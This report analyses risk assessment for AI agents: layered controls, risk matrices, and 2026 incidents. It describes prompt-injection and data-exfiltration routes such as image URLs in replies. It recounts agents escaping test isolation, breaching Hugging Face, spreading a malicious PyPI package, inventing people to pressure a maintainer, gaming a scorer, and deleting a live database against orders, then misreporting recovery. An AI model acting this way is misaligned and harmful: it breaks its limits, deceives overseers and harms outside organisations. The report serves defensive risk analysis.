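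Ord and colleagues accept that an error in an ordinary risk estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. When the estimate is close to zero, however, almost any other value is higher. Their test case was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for such a disaster, but no one can be that confident of having made no mistake.

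Another objection is that the argument applies to every analysis, so nothing could count as safe. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion helps, because two arguments are less likely to both be flawed than one is alone. For an agent, a second team could test the controls using different methods. The correction also hardly matters for larger probabilities. The retailer's 6% yearly chance of a leak would barely change if the analysis had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong.

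### A layered design for Kubernetes

Kubernetes is an open-source system that companies use to run software across many machines. *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the October 2026 security design for agents that run cloud servers, shows what layering looks like in detail. It has seven technical layers:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Identity | Gives each agent its own short-lived credentials |
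| Authorisation | Rejects forbidden changes at the server that controls the cluster |
| Isolation | Runs code the agent writes in a sealed-off environment |
| Network | Blocks outside connections except to a short list of addresses |
| Tool gateway | Checks every tool call and its details against a policy |
| Data and secrets | Keeps passwords out of what the agent reads |
| Detection | Watches for unusual behaviour and can stop it |

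An additional governance layer covers human approval, limits on spending and the number of changes, and how much the agent may do alone. Each control must hold even if an attacker already controls every tool call the agent makes. None of the main protections therefore depends on the model behaving well, which removes one shared cause of failure.

In one worked example, an attacker plants a log line that tells any agent reading it to shut down a shop's checkout service by reducing its running copies to zero. A separate reader agent passes the log to the planning agent as quoted text. If the planning agent still tries to shut down the service, the gateway refuses. If the gateway is misconfigured, the server that controls the cluster rejects the change. The paper concludes that the attack has to defeat "three independent enforcement points".

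That count is too high. Quoting the log works only if the planning agent treats it as data, and the paper says elsewhere that marking text this way reduces injection but does not eliminate it. The other two points enforce nearly the same rule, since both forbid zero copies. An agent that cuts the service from fifty copies to one would get past both, and customers might notice little difference between one and none. The only remaining check would be the person who has to approve such changes in production.

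The layers also share components. The paper's trusted components include the cluster's control software, the gateway, the policy engines and the identity provider. If a flaw in the identity provider let an attacker act as an administrator, the attacker could bypass the gateway, and the rule at the server wouldn't apply because it covers only the agents' accounts.

The paper lists five residual risks. The policy may allow harmful actions, and the isolation software and policy engines may have flaws. A hijacked agent can also write a misleading summary or propose a subtly harmful change that only a careful reviewer will catch. Sensitive data can leave through the connection to the model's provider, which the network rules have to permit. With so many separate policies, some may become inconsistent with each other. More layers of the same kind wouldn't stop a permitted action or a misleading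 summary, because every layer would correctly let it through.

The paper reports no measured attack rates, but it proposes ways to get them. For each enforcement point, testers would switch off the layers above it and check that it can stop the attack alone. That would show that a layer works without the others, but not that the layers fail on different attacks. To test that, they could run the same attacks against each layer separately and count how many get past more than one. If two layers each miss 1% of 10,000 attacks, we would expect about one attack to get past both if their failures are independent, and about 11 if a tenth of their failures are shared. This experiment is feasible and would give much better evidence than multiplying the layers' miss rates.

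### How much imperfect layers still help

Adding layers still helps. Even if the retailer's two filters share a tenth of their failures, the second reduces the chance that an injection gets through from 1 in 100 to 1 in 925. If each successful injection costs $10 million, the expected loss per attempt falls from $100,000 to about $10,800.

Measured reductions are smaller but still worthwhile. VentureBeat reports from the Opus 4.8 system card that an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment without safeguards, and on 2.09% with them. If attempts were independent, safeguards would raise the number of attempts needed for an even chance of success from about 10 to about 33. For Opus 5, ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that the success rate drops to "~0" with layered defences. The strength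 of that evidence depends on how many different attacks Anthropic tried.

The extra attempts matter because each one gives the defenders another chance to notice. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt has a probability d of leading staff to shut the attacker out. Even an attacker who never gives up then succeeds with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

When p is 1% and d is 5%, this probability is about 17%, far below the 95% for 300 unnoticed attempts. If staff notice one failed attempt in five, it falls to about 5%. An alert that catches only a small share of failed attempts can therefore reduce the risk more than a better filter, as long as someone acts on it.

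Better training can help too. In the experiment with the two attack tools, the researchers built PIPETTE, a system that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and then trains the agent to resist them. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded against the trained agents less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their injections around 250 times still broke as many as 10% of the 40 weak spots. One agent completed 64.95% of its ordinary tasks after training, up from 61.86%.

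Other layers interfere more with the agent's work. PromptGuard, which discards any document it flags, blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE in one test, but the agent using it completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks because the discarded documents contained information it needed.

Detection may also help less against an attacker who can get the same model, because they could practise on a private copy, where failed attempts raise no alarm, and send the retailer only the injection that works.

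## Risk matrices and why agent threats stay rated high

Few companies know their controls' failure rates well enough to calculate risk from them. Many instead rate likelihood and impact in words, then use a grid called a risk matrix to combine the two into one rating. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, lists uses as varied as terrorism analysis, highway construction and climate risk, and notes that little research had tested whether the matrices improve decisions.

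Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, use this grid in a threat-modelling method for AI agents:

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Moderate (3) | High (6) | Very High (9) |
| Moderate | Low (2) | Moderate (4) | High (6) |
| Low | Very Low (1) | Low (2) | Moderate (3) |

Each score is likelihood times impact, both rated from 1 to 3. If the assessor holds impact fixed and lets controls change only the likelihood, the residual score can't fall below the impact rating, which is 3 for a High-impact threat. The filter and segmentation on the million records made a total loss 200 times less likely, but on this grid a change in likelihood can cut a score by at most a factor of three.

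The label in the bottom right-hand cell is also a choice. Van hamme and colleagues use Moderate, but a company could reasonably use High, reasoning that a ruinous loss deserves attention however rare it is. Every High-impact threat would then stay rated High, however unlikely the company made it.

### A developer and an assistant

The MATRA case study is about OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In the scenario, a developer who runs an online booking platform alone instructs the assistant over Telegram and lets it answer customers' email. The assistant can run shell commands, browse the web, edit files and query the live database, which also serves the website and the payment system. A settings file in its workspace contains the database credentials.

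The developer first judges, for each asset, how bad it would be if someone disclosed it, altered it or made it unavailable. A High impact means major disruption, significant financial loss or serious damage to reputation, with a recovery that is slow or perhaps impossible. Eight of the nine resulting scenarios have a High impact, including stolen passwords, leaked source code and fraudulent messages to customers. The best possible score for these eight is therefore 3. The ninth scenario, false entries in the assistant's long-term memory, has a Moderate impact.

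Likelihood comes from an attack tree, a diagram that breaks a scenario into objectives the attacker must achieve and lists the routes to each. For each route, the assessor compares the attacker's skill with the skill required, estimates the chance of success against the existing controls, and combines the two in another small grid. An attacker will take the easiest route to each objective but has to achieve all of them, so the hardest objective sets the rating for the scenario:

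likelihood = min over objectives (max over routes to that objective)

### Stealing the customer data

In one scenario, a malicious customer sends a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment. The attacker wants to manipulate the assistant into collecting other customers' records and to exfiltrate those records.

The assistant can send the data out by email or with curl, a command-line program for transferring data. It can also put the data into the web address of an image in its Telegram reply to the developer. Telegram fetches such images automatically, which sends the data to the attacker's website without anyone clicking.

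| Set-up | Manipulating the assistant | Getting the data out | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | High | High | Very High (9) |
| Shell commands run in a sandbox with no network | High | High | Very High (9) |
| Outgoing email and web addresses restricted as well | High | Low | Moderate (3) |

The sandbox, a sealed-off environment, stops curl, but the email tool and the Telegram connection run outside it, so the easiest way to get data out is as easy as before. The high residual rating is correct here because the attacker can still take every record.

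To reach 3, the developer has to restrict which addresses the assistant can write to, and remove or rewrite any web address in its replies that contains encoded data. The assistant remains just as easy to manipulate, because it has to read customers' mail.

Even the 3 may be optimistic. The attacker in this scenario is a customer, and the assistant's job includes replying to customers, so a list of permitted addresses that covers all customers would include the attacker. The developer would need a narrower rule, such as allowing a reply to contain only the recipient's own data. Stripping web addresses can also fail, because it depends on recognising the encoded data.

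### Corrupting the bookings

Another scenario has no attacker. The developer asks the assistant to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The assistant writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition "unpaid", so it cancels the paid bookings too. Customers get cancellation notices, and the payment system tries to refund them.

In this scenario, the assistant has to write a wrong command and the database has to run it. Van hamme and colleagues rate the likelihood of the mistake as Moderate and of the command running as High. The scenario's likelihood is therefore Moderate, and its risk is 2 (likelihood) × 3 (impact) = 6, or High. If the assistant's database login is read-only, the likelihood of the command running drops to Low and the risk drops to 3.

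The impact rating of High is questionable. The case study's table of impacts rates deliberate corruption of the database High but accidental corruption Moderate. The method gives each scenario the highest impact across all threat sources, so accidental corruption is also rated High. With a Moderate impact, the risk would have been 2 (Low) instead of 4 (Moderate).

The read-only login also prevents the assistant from doing what the developer asked. The paper suggests instead having a person confirm each change before the database makes it permanent. This keeps the assistant useful, but it depends on the developer noticing a missing condition.

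### What a score of 3 can mean

According to the paper, the read-only login "eliminates the action execution objective entirely", but the objective is still rated Low because the scale has no lower level. The US military standard has an "Eliminated" level for accidents that can no longer happen, whereas MATRA's grid gives a removed capability the same score as an unlikely event, 3.

In this deployment, Low may still be the safer rating. The settings file in the workspace contains database credentials, and if they still allow changes, the assistant could use them when its own login fails. The read-only login is a hard limit only if the developer also removes or restricts those credentials. An assessor can't record in the score whether the limit is hard, either.

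An assessor could instead delete the scenario, since MATRA's trees contain only routes that the system's design allows. But the register would then omit the login, and nobody would have a reason to reopen the scenario if a later update restored write access.

A single cell can cover very different expected losses. Suppose the developer defines Low likelihood as under 10% a year, and a theft of the customer data would cost $500,000. The expected loss is $45,000 a year if the likelihood is 9%, but only $50 if it is 0.01%. Both score 3, as does a trivial annoyance that happens every week, because High likelihood times Low impact is also 3.

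Some High-impact scenarios can't even get down to a risk score of 3. In the grid that combines skill with the chance of success, a route well within the attacker's abilities is rated Moderate even when controls make success unlikely. If every objective has at least one such route, the scenario's likelihood is at least Moderate and its risk score is at least 6.

### Limitations of the method

Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that taking the easiest route can underestimate the risk when several moderate routes interact. Suppose there are ten routes to an objective, each with an independent 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is

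1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

but the rule gives the objective the rating of a single 20% route. They recommend looking at all the routes alongside the easiest one, which would also give the sandbox some credit for closing a route.

Taking the hardest objective has the opposite effect. If two objectives each have an independent 50% chance, an attacker achieves both only 25% of the time, but the rule rates the attack as if the chance were 50%. The two errors may partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

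The likelihood ratings are expert judgements, and the paper suggests calibrating them with data from attack tests or operational logs. A tree can contain only attacks that the analyst knows about or that appear in published catalogues. The case study covers a single agent, so it doesn't test how well the method handles several agents that exchange messages. It also leaves out privacy-specific threats.

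### Fixed or re-rated impact

In MATRA's worked examples, the impact rating stays the same after the developer adds controls. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, instead allows the impact to be rated again under its Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework, which *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* introduced. According to GovTech's *Controls for agentic systems*, a control can either make a failure less likely or reduce its impact by limiting its scope or severity.

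GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* applies the framework to an agent that checks facts. The risk that it deletes database tables scores 1 out of 5 for both impact and likelihood, because the agent can only read the database. The ARC paper rates the impact of the same risk at 3 out of 5 for an agent that builds web apps for people who can't program, partly because the apps are only in a test environment. GovTech therefore rates impact by what an agent can damage in its particular setting, whereas MATRA keeps the impact at High even with a read-only login.

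The fact-checker gets its score of 1 before the team chooses controls. The example treats read-only access as part of the system, and the risk falls below the threshold for further attention, so the team doesn't list that access as a control, even though it made the risk small. GovTech gives no standard template for the later step of assessing residual risk, and the example describes the remaining risk in words, without scores.

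The retailer's email assistant shows how the two practices differ. GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* suggests an impact of 5 for losses above $1 million and 2 for losses below $10,000. A likelihood of 4 means that the event is likely and has happened in comparable systems, and 1 means that it would take a highly unlikely combination of factors. With those scales, the one-customer login might change the ratings like this:

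| What the assessor rates | Impact | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old login: an injection leaks the whole database | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| New login, impact fixed: an injection leaks the whole database | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| New login, impact re-rated: an injection leaks one record | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The product of likelihood and impact is higher in the row with the re-rated impact than in the row with the fixed impact, even though only the re-rated row shows that the loss is smaller. Both rows are correct, but they describe different events.

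If the impact rating is fixed, the score doesn't show how much the login reduces the loss. A very good mail filter might also bring the likelihood down to 1 and get the same score of 5, even though the agent could still reach all 200,000 records. Teams have less reason to narrow an agent's access when the score doesn't reflect the smaller loss.

Re-rating hides the fact that the loss returns to $10 million if the limit fails. It also tempts assessors to replace the largest loss with the typical one. The register should probably include both rows, since neither is enough by itself.

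The dollar bands are also a problem because the top one has no upper limit. Reducing a loss from $10 million to $1.1 million leaves the impact at 5, while a further reduction to $900,000 lowers it to 4.

Whether impact is fixed or re-rated also affects which risks an organisation reviews again. Under GovTech's sample thresholds, cautious organisations, such as hospitals and banks, keep every risk with an impact of at least 4 on the list, whatever its likelihood. The retailer's leak would stay on that list permanently if its impact were fixed, but would drop off if its impact were re-rated to 2.

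The "moderate" threshold can be less cautious than the "aggressive" one. Moderate organisations keep only risks that score at least 3 on both impact and likelihood, so they would drop a $10 million leak with a likelihood of 2. Aggressive organisations keep any risk with an impact of 5.

### What 272 experts expected from mitigation

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts a version of the question of how far severity ratings fall after mitigation (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey covered 24 risks to society over five years, such as AI-enabled weapons and the concentration of power.

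For each risk, the experts distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this once assuming that organisations and governments add no new AI-specific mitigations, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Average severity was between 0.36 and 0.53 points lower with these efforts, with a median reduction of 0.44.

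That average combines the chance of harm with its size. If the experts move 11 percentage points of probability from catastrophic to negligible, the average falls by 0.11 × 4 = 0.44. It falls by the same amount if they move 44 points from substantial (3) to minor (2), which leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. The average alone therefore can't show whether mitigation affects the worst outcome.

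Saeri and colleagues also report that, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, mitigation lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe from 21.5% to about 12%. Moving roughly 10 percentage points out of the top level lowers the average severity rating by 0.1 to 0.4, depending on which lower levels they move to. All 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe after mitigation. The experts therefore expected mitigation to make the worst outcomes less likely but not to rule them out. However, the scale has a fixed definition of "catastrophic", so mitigation could only have changed its probability.

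The levels are also very unevenly spaced. Substantial harm means financial losses of $1 million to $100 million, severe harm $100 million to $10 billion, and catastrophic harm more than $100 billion, so a fall of 0.44 levels can't be converted into a dollar amount. The survey measures opinion, and its experts may have imagined quite different mitigations because the description was deliberately brief. It is therefore weak evidence of how a read-only login changes the risk from one company's agent.

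### Cox's criticism

In *Risk Analysis*, Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%. They can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which he calls range compression. A review in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, also lists range compression among the known flaws of matrices.

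A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose the booking developer defines High likelihood as over 50% a year and Moderate impact as $10,000 to $100,000:

| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the customer data | 9% | $500,000 | $45,000 | Low × High = 3 |
| Mistaken refunds | 60% | $12,000 | $7,200 | High × Moderate = 6 |

The refunds score twice as high, but the expected loss from the theft is more than six times larger. A developer who works down the list by score would deal with the refunds first.

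Cox found that risk matrices can be "worse than useless" when the more frequent risks are also the less severe ones, because the matrices can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. The blog Eight to Late (2009) notes that this pattern is quite common. It may be especially common for agents with good controls, because a company that makes its High-impact threats unlikely and tolerates frequent small mistakes will have this pattern in its risk register.

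Cox also objects to using the categories to allocate resources. In the theft scenario, the sandbox leaves the score at 9, and the two further restrictions bring it down to 3. Without the sandbox, curl would still be a way out, but someone deciding what to pay for might conclude from the scores that the sandbox was a waste of money.

Severity ratings are also subjective when the consequences are uncertain, as with the retailer's leak, so different people can give the same risk opposite ratings.

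*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. One option is a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance of each size of loss separately. Matrices remain popular, however. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) describes their growing use in weather warnings and aims to make them more coherent rather than abandon them.

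### The case for coarse grids

Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, defends matrices as a practical tool for groups because they produce results quickly and get people talking, which he thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating. He accepts that inexperienced or biased users can get misleading ratings. Responding to Cox, he agrees that matrices need caution and explanation, but objects that the only table of consequences in Cox's article is a poor example of how to define them. Clear definitions, such as GovTech's dollar bands, reduce disagreement about which level to choose, but they don't remove the floor, and two losses in the same band still get the same rating.

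Van hamme and colleagues chose coarse scales to limit how much subjective judgement can affect the result. A developer working alone has no loss data or statistician, so choosing between "Low" and "Moderate" is more honest than inventing a probability of 3.7%. Each route in the tree also has its own rating, so anyone who doubts the final 3 for the data theft can find the rating for outgoing email and check whether the attacker's address is on the permitted list.

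This is a good reason to use the attack tree, but a weaker reason to multiply the final ratings. The developer could keep the tree, report likelihood and impact separately, and mark removed routes as "removed" instead of "Low". A short explanation of each rating would also help. OpenClaw's own threat model rates the residual risk from attackers who scan the internet for exposed installations as Medium, and gives the reason that public gateways are discoverable. The reason is more useful than the rating because it gives the developer something to fix.

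## What real agent incidents show

The attacks on the booking platform were hypothetical. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each published an account of agents that had attacked real organisations during security tests. Unlike a rating grid, these accounts describe which controls failed and how much damage followed. For each incident, an assessor would want to know which control should have made the event unlikely, which should have contained it, what actually limited the loss, and what larger loss was possible.

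### The Hugging Face breach

ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. In July 2026, OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model trained to be very persistent. To measure the models' maximum capability, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block dangerous activity in its products. This removed most of the controls that normally make an attack unlikely, so the company was relying on containment. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment with no direct internet access and fetched software from Artifactory, a package server inside OpenAI's research network.

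All the agents shared one server, which could make outside requests that the agents couldn't make themselves. They used previously unknown flaws in the server to reach the internet, and they also used it to leave each other messages. The server was therefore a common cause of failure for two separations, one between the agents and the internet and the other between the agents themselves.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Three researchers from Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

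Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents tried to fool the automated scorer instead, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system. They went from one worker to administrator-level access in several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

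Hugging Face limited the loss by detecting the intrusion and cutting off access on July 13. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. By the time Hugging Face cut off access, a large share of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator METR identified. METR doesn't know why. The agents' narrow aim probably also limited the loss. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

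The loss could have been larger. On July 13, agents modified a private Hugging Face code repository and proposed merging a change. The change never reached a release, but if it had, harmful code could have spread to the platform's users. It is uncertain how much further the agents could have gone, because OpenAI describes their access to one cluster as equivalent to an administrator's but read-only, and METR did not assess the extent of the compromise.

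In a similar near miss inside OpenAI, agents replaced the package server's copy of a trusted software image with one they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the replacement, but a machine could have run it automatically if the company's systems had restarted that machine at the wrong time.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's first disclosure, on July 21, led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. The models' task was to retrieve hidden text from another machine in a fictional company's network. The models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

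The filters against misuse were off, as they were at OpenAI, so the models' own training was the main thing making an attack on outsiders unlikely. The models also lacked the isolation that should have contained them.

The three models did different kinds of damage. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

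PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package, which ended the spread. If it had stayed up for a day and kept running on 15 systems an hour, it would have run on 360 systems. The real number might have been lower, since automatic scanners may account for many of the early downloads. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed the intrusion.

In September, Anthropic corrected its account. The first search had missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was involved in January 2026. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity. In the correction, Anthropic also said that Opus 4.7 had deleted records belonging to the company it attacked.

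Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models treated the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. It now thinks this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, despite considerable evidence that the internet was real.

The correction also makes the third model's decision to stop less reassuring. When Anthropic reran that model from points in the original transcript, it kept attacking in most reruns, so a threat model shouldn't count the stop as a control.

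### Internet access on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested seven models as agents on simulated networks, in 122 runs. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

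Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This rate is not reliable because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to put pressure on the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, which could otherwise have reached anyone who installed the project. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

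The behaviour began on July 25. AISI noticed it on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The barrier between the agents and AISI's other systems held, though no agent tried to break through it.

### A deleted production database

Those agents were all being tested and had been told to attack something. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was using Replit's coding agent for ordinary work, building an application. Lemkin reported that the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives.

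Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. That instruction should have made a deletion unlikely, but nothing enforced it, and the agent could alter live data as well as test data. The agent deleted data and then told him the deletion could not be reversed. He tried the platform's rollback function anyway, and it restored the data.

The rollback worked because Replit had kept an earlier version that survived the deletion. If the agent had also destroyed that version, Lemkin could have lost the database permanently. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases, which enforces a limit that had previously been only an instruction.

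### Failed isolation and excessive permission

OpenAI's agents broke through a boundary the company had set. Lemkin's agent stayed within its technical permissions, which were too broad. AISI's agents also used a connection AISI had chosen to give them. Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify because Anthropic did not mean to allow internet access, but the models did not have to bypass any barrier to get it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that Mythos 5 had internet access by mistake in Anthropic's tests and by design in AISI's.

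This classification covers only the limits that each agent's operator controlled. None of the organisations the agents attacked had given permission.

| Case | What the operator assumed | What was true | What could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The package server gave agents software but no way out | The server had unknown flaws that led to the internet | A determined attack on the server |
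| Anthropic | The test machines were offline | They were online | Trying to open a web page from each machine |
| AISI | Agents would use the internet only for tools | Some used it to target people | Reconsidering the decision to allow open access |
| Lemkin | The agent would obey an instruction to change nothing | It could delete live data | Trying a harmless change with the agent's login |

The errors would also appear in different places in an estimate of the blast radius. OpenAI's assessor would have counted isolation as a working limit, and it then failed. Anthropic's assessor would have counted a limit that never existed. AISI had no network limit to count, so the blast radius covered much of the public internet from the first run. AISI had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

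A login that couldn't alter live data would have been enough for Lemkin. OpenAI's problem was harder, because its agents already had no direct internet access. On July 5, OpenAI took the package server offline after finding that agents had taken it over. It brought a rebuilt version online the next day with the known flaws blocked, but agents reached the internet again in less than 48 hours through a different flaw. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI removed the server from that environment.

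### The case for detection and response

These incidents can also be read as a success for fallible controls. Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after they first got into its production systems. PyPI's checks removed a malicious package in about an hour, and AISI contained its incident within about an hour of the alert. A maintainer spotted and rejected bad code. All of these defences could have failed, but together they kept the known losses far below what the agents' access might have allowed. On this view, a threat model that rates such agents by their worst case ignores the controls that did most to limit the losses.

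Detection was much worse elsewhere than at Hugging Face and PyPI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also found instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents, but they advised that the run could continue. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face breach until July 20, a week after Hugging Face had cut them off. Anthropic took even longer to discover its January incident, which it found in August.

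The defences that worked best were often run by organisations other than the agent's developer, such as Hugging Face's security team in OpenAI's case and PyPI in Anthropic's. A company assessing its own agent can't assume that every outsider the agent might harm will be as alert, since two of the organisations that Claude models broke into had noticed nothing.

Even the quickest response left time for a much larger loss. The agents at Hugging Face gained administrator-level access within 13 hours and kept it for about another day. They spent that time looking for information about a scorer. An attacker who wanted to destroy or sell data could have done far more harm with the same access. Detection and response seem to have reduced the typical loss here, but the agents' choice of target did at least as much to keep it small.

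Better monitoring would help. OpenAI claims that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in tests, but another monitor, which reviews written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

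### How far the evidence goes

The tests ran without many of the safeguards that customers' agents have, so their attack rates don't carry over to ordinary use. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding its products' instructions and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100 in some set-ups. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents.

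A hundredfold reduction may still be too little at the scale on which companies run agents. Suppose one run in 1,000 would start a break-in without the safeguards, and one in 100,000 with them. Across 20,000 runs, at least one break-in is almost certain without safeguards, and the chance is still about 18% with them. One could be enough, since the first agents to use OpenAI's message board soon had hundreds of others helping them. (METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, but the failure rates here are invented.)

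Reporting is selective too. The public knows about Anthropic's incidents because Anthropic searched for them and chose to publish what it found, and it began searching only after OpenAI's disclosure. Nobody knows how many similar incidents other companies have missed or kept private. A dramatic breach is harder to hide than a small one, so published cases may overstate the usual loss. They may also leave out serious undetected intrusions.

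Outside investigators can correct some of this, within the limits they agree on with the company. According to The Decoder, METR thinks such an investigation should ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR's work at OpenAI did not cover that question, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, or OpenAI's handling of the incident. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from METR's report, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where the report notes otherwise. METR is also investigating the four Anthropic incidents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that work as separate from the report on Anthropic's research that METR published on November 5.

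The small losses in these cases are weak evidence about the largest possible loss. None of the seven incidents here, counting Anthropic's four separately, is known to have been catastrophic. By the same 95% bound that applies to a test with no failures, up to 35% of such incidents could be catastrophic. This bound is valid only if the seven are a random sample, which they aren't.

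## Deciding whether to accept a high residual risk

AISI accepted a risk when it gave its agents open internet access. Every organisation that runs an agent makes a similar decision, even if nobody writes it down. Even with a risk rating, someone still has to judge whether the agent is worth the risk that remains.

### Four choices

After the company has added the filter and the segmentation, the agent with access to a million records loses an average of 595 records a year and has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of losing all of them. At the retailer's figure of $50 a record, the average loss is $29,750 a year and the largest possible loss is $50 million.

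The company can accept this risk and run the agent as it is. It can reduce the risk further, for instance by deleting the 900,000 records the agent doesn't need. It can transfer part of the cost by buying insurance or making the agent's supplier liable in the contract. Or it can decide not to deploy the agent.

Companies often combine these approaches. If the largest possible loss is $50 million and an insurance policy pays up to $20 million, the company still bears the other $30 million, so it has accepted that part of the risk, even if unintentionally. Insurance also changes only who pays for the loss, and doesn't undo the harm to customers whose records have become public.

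David C recommends considering the last choice where the remaining risk of prompt injection is intolerable. He wants the people who own the risk, and not only the security team, to know that it will remain. He gives no threshold, so each organisation has to work out how much risk it can tolerate. It can also apply the advice to single tasks. For example, the retailer could let its assistant answer delivery questions and leave refunds to clerks.

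### The risk owner

Companies in industries such as nuclear power and aviation often justify this kind of decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares this tradition with the safety cases that AI researchers have recently sketched for the most capable models.

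In the older tradition, after engineers have eliminated or reduced the hazards, a *risk owner*, also called a duty holder, decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. The developers document everything they did about the remaining risks, and a hazard log records which hazards still need work.

A risk owner needs the power to spend money on controls or stop the deployment. A security analyst who rates an agent's risk as high but can't switch the agent off doesn't own that risk. Even an owner who can stop the deployment may judge the risk poorly if others bear the loss. Feakins and colleagues write that the people affected, including users and regulators, need to decide how much residual risk they will tolerate, but leave the final decision on each risk to its owner.

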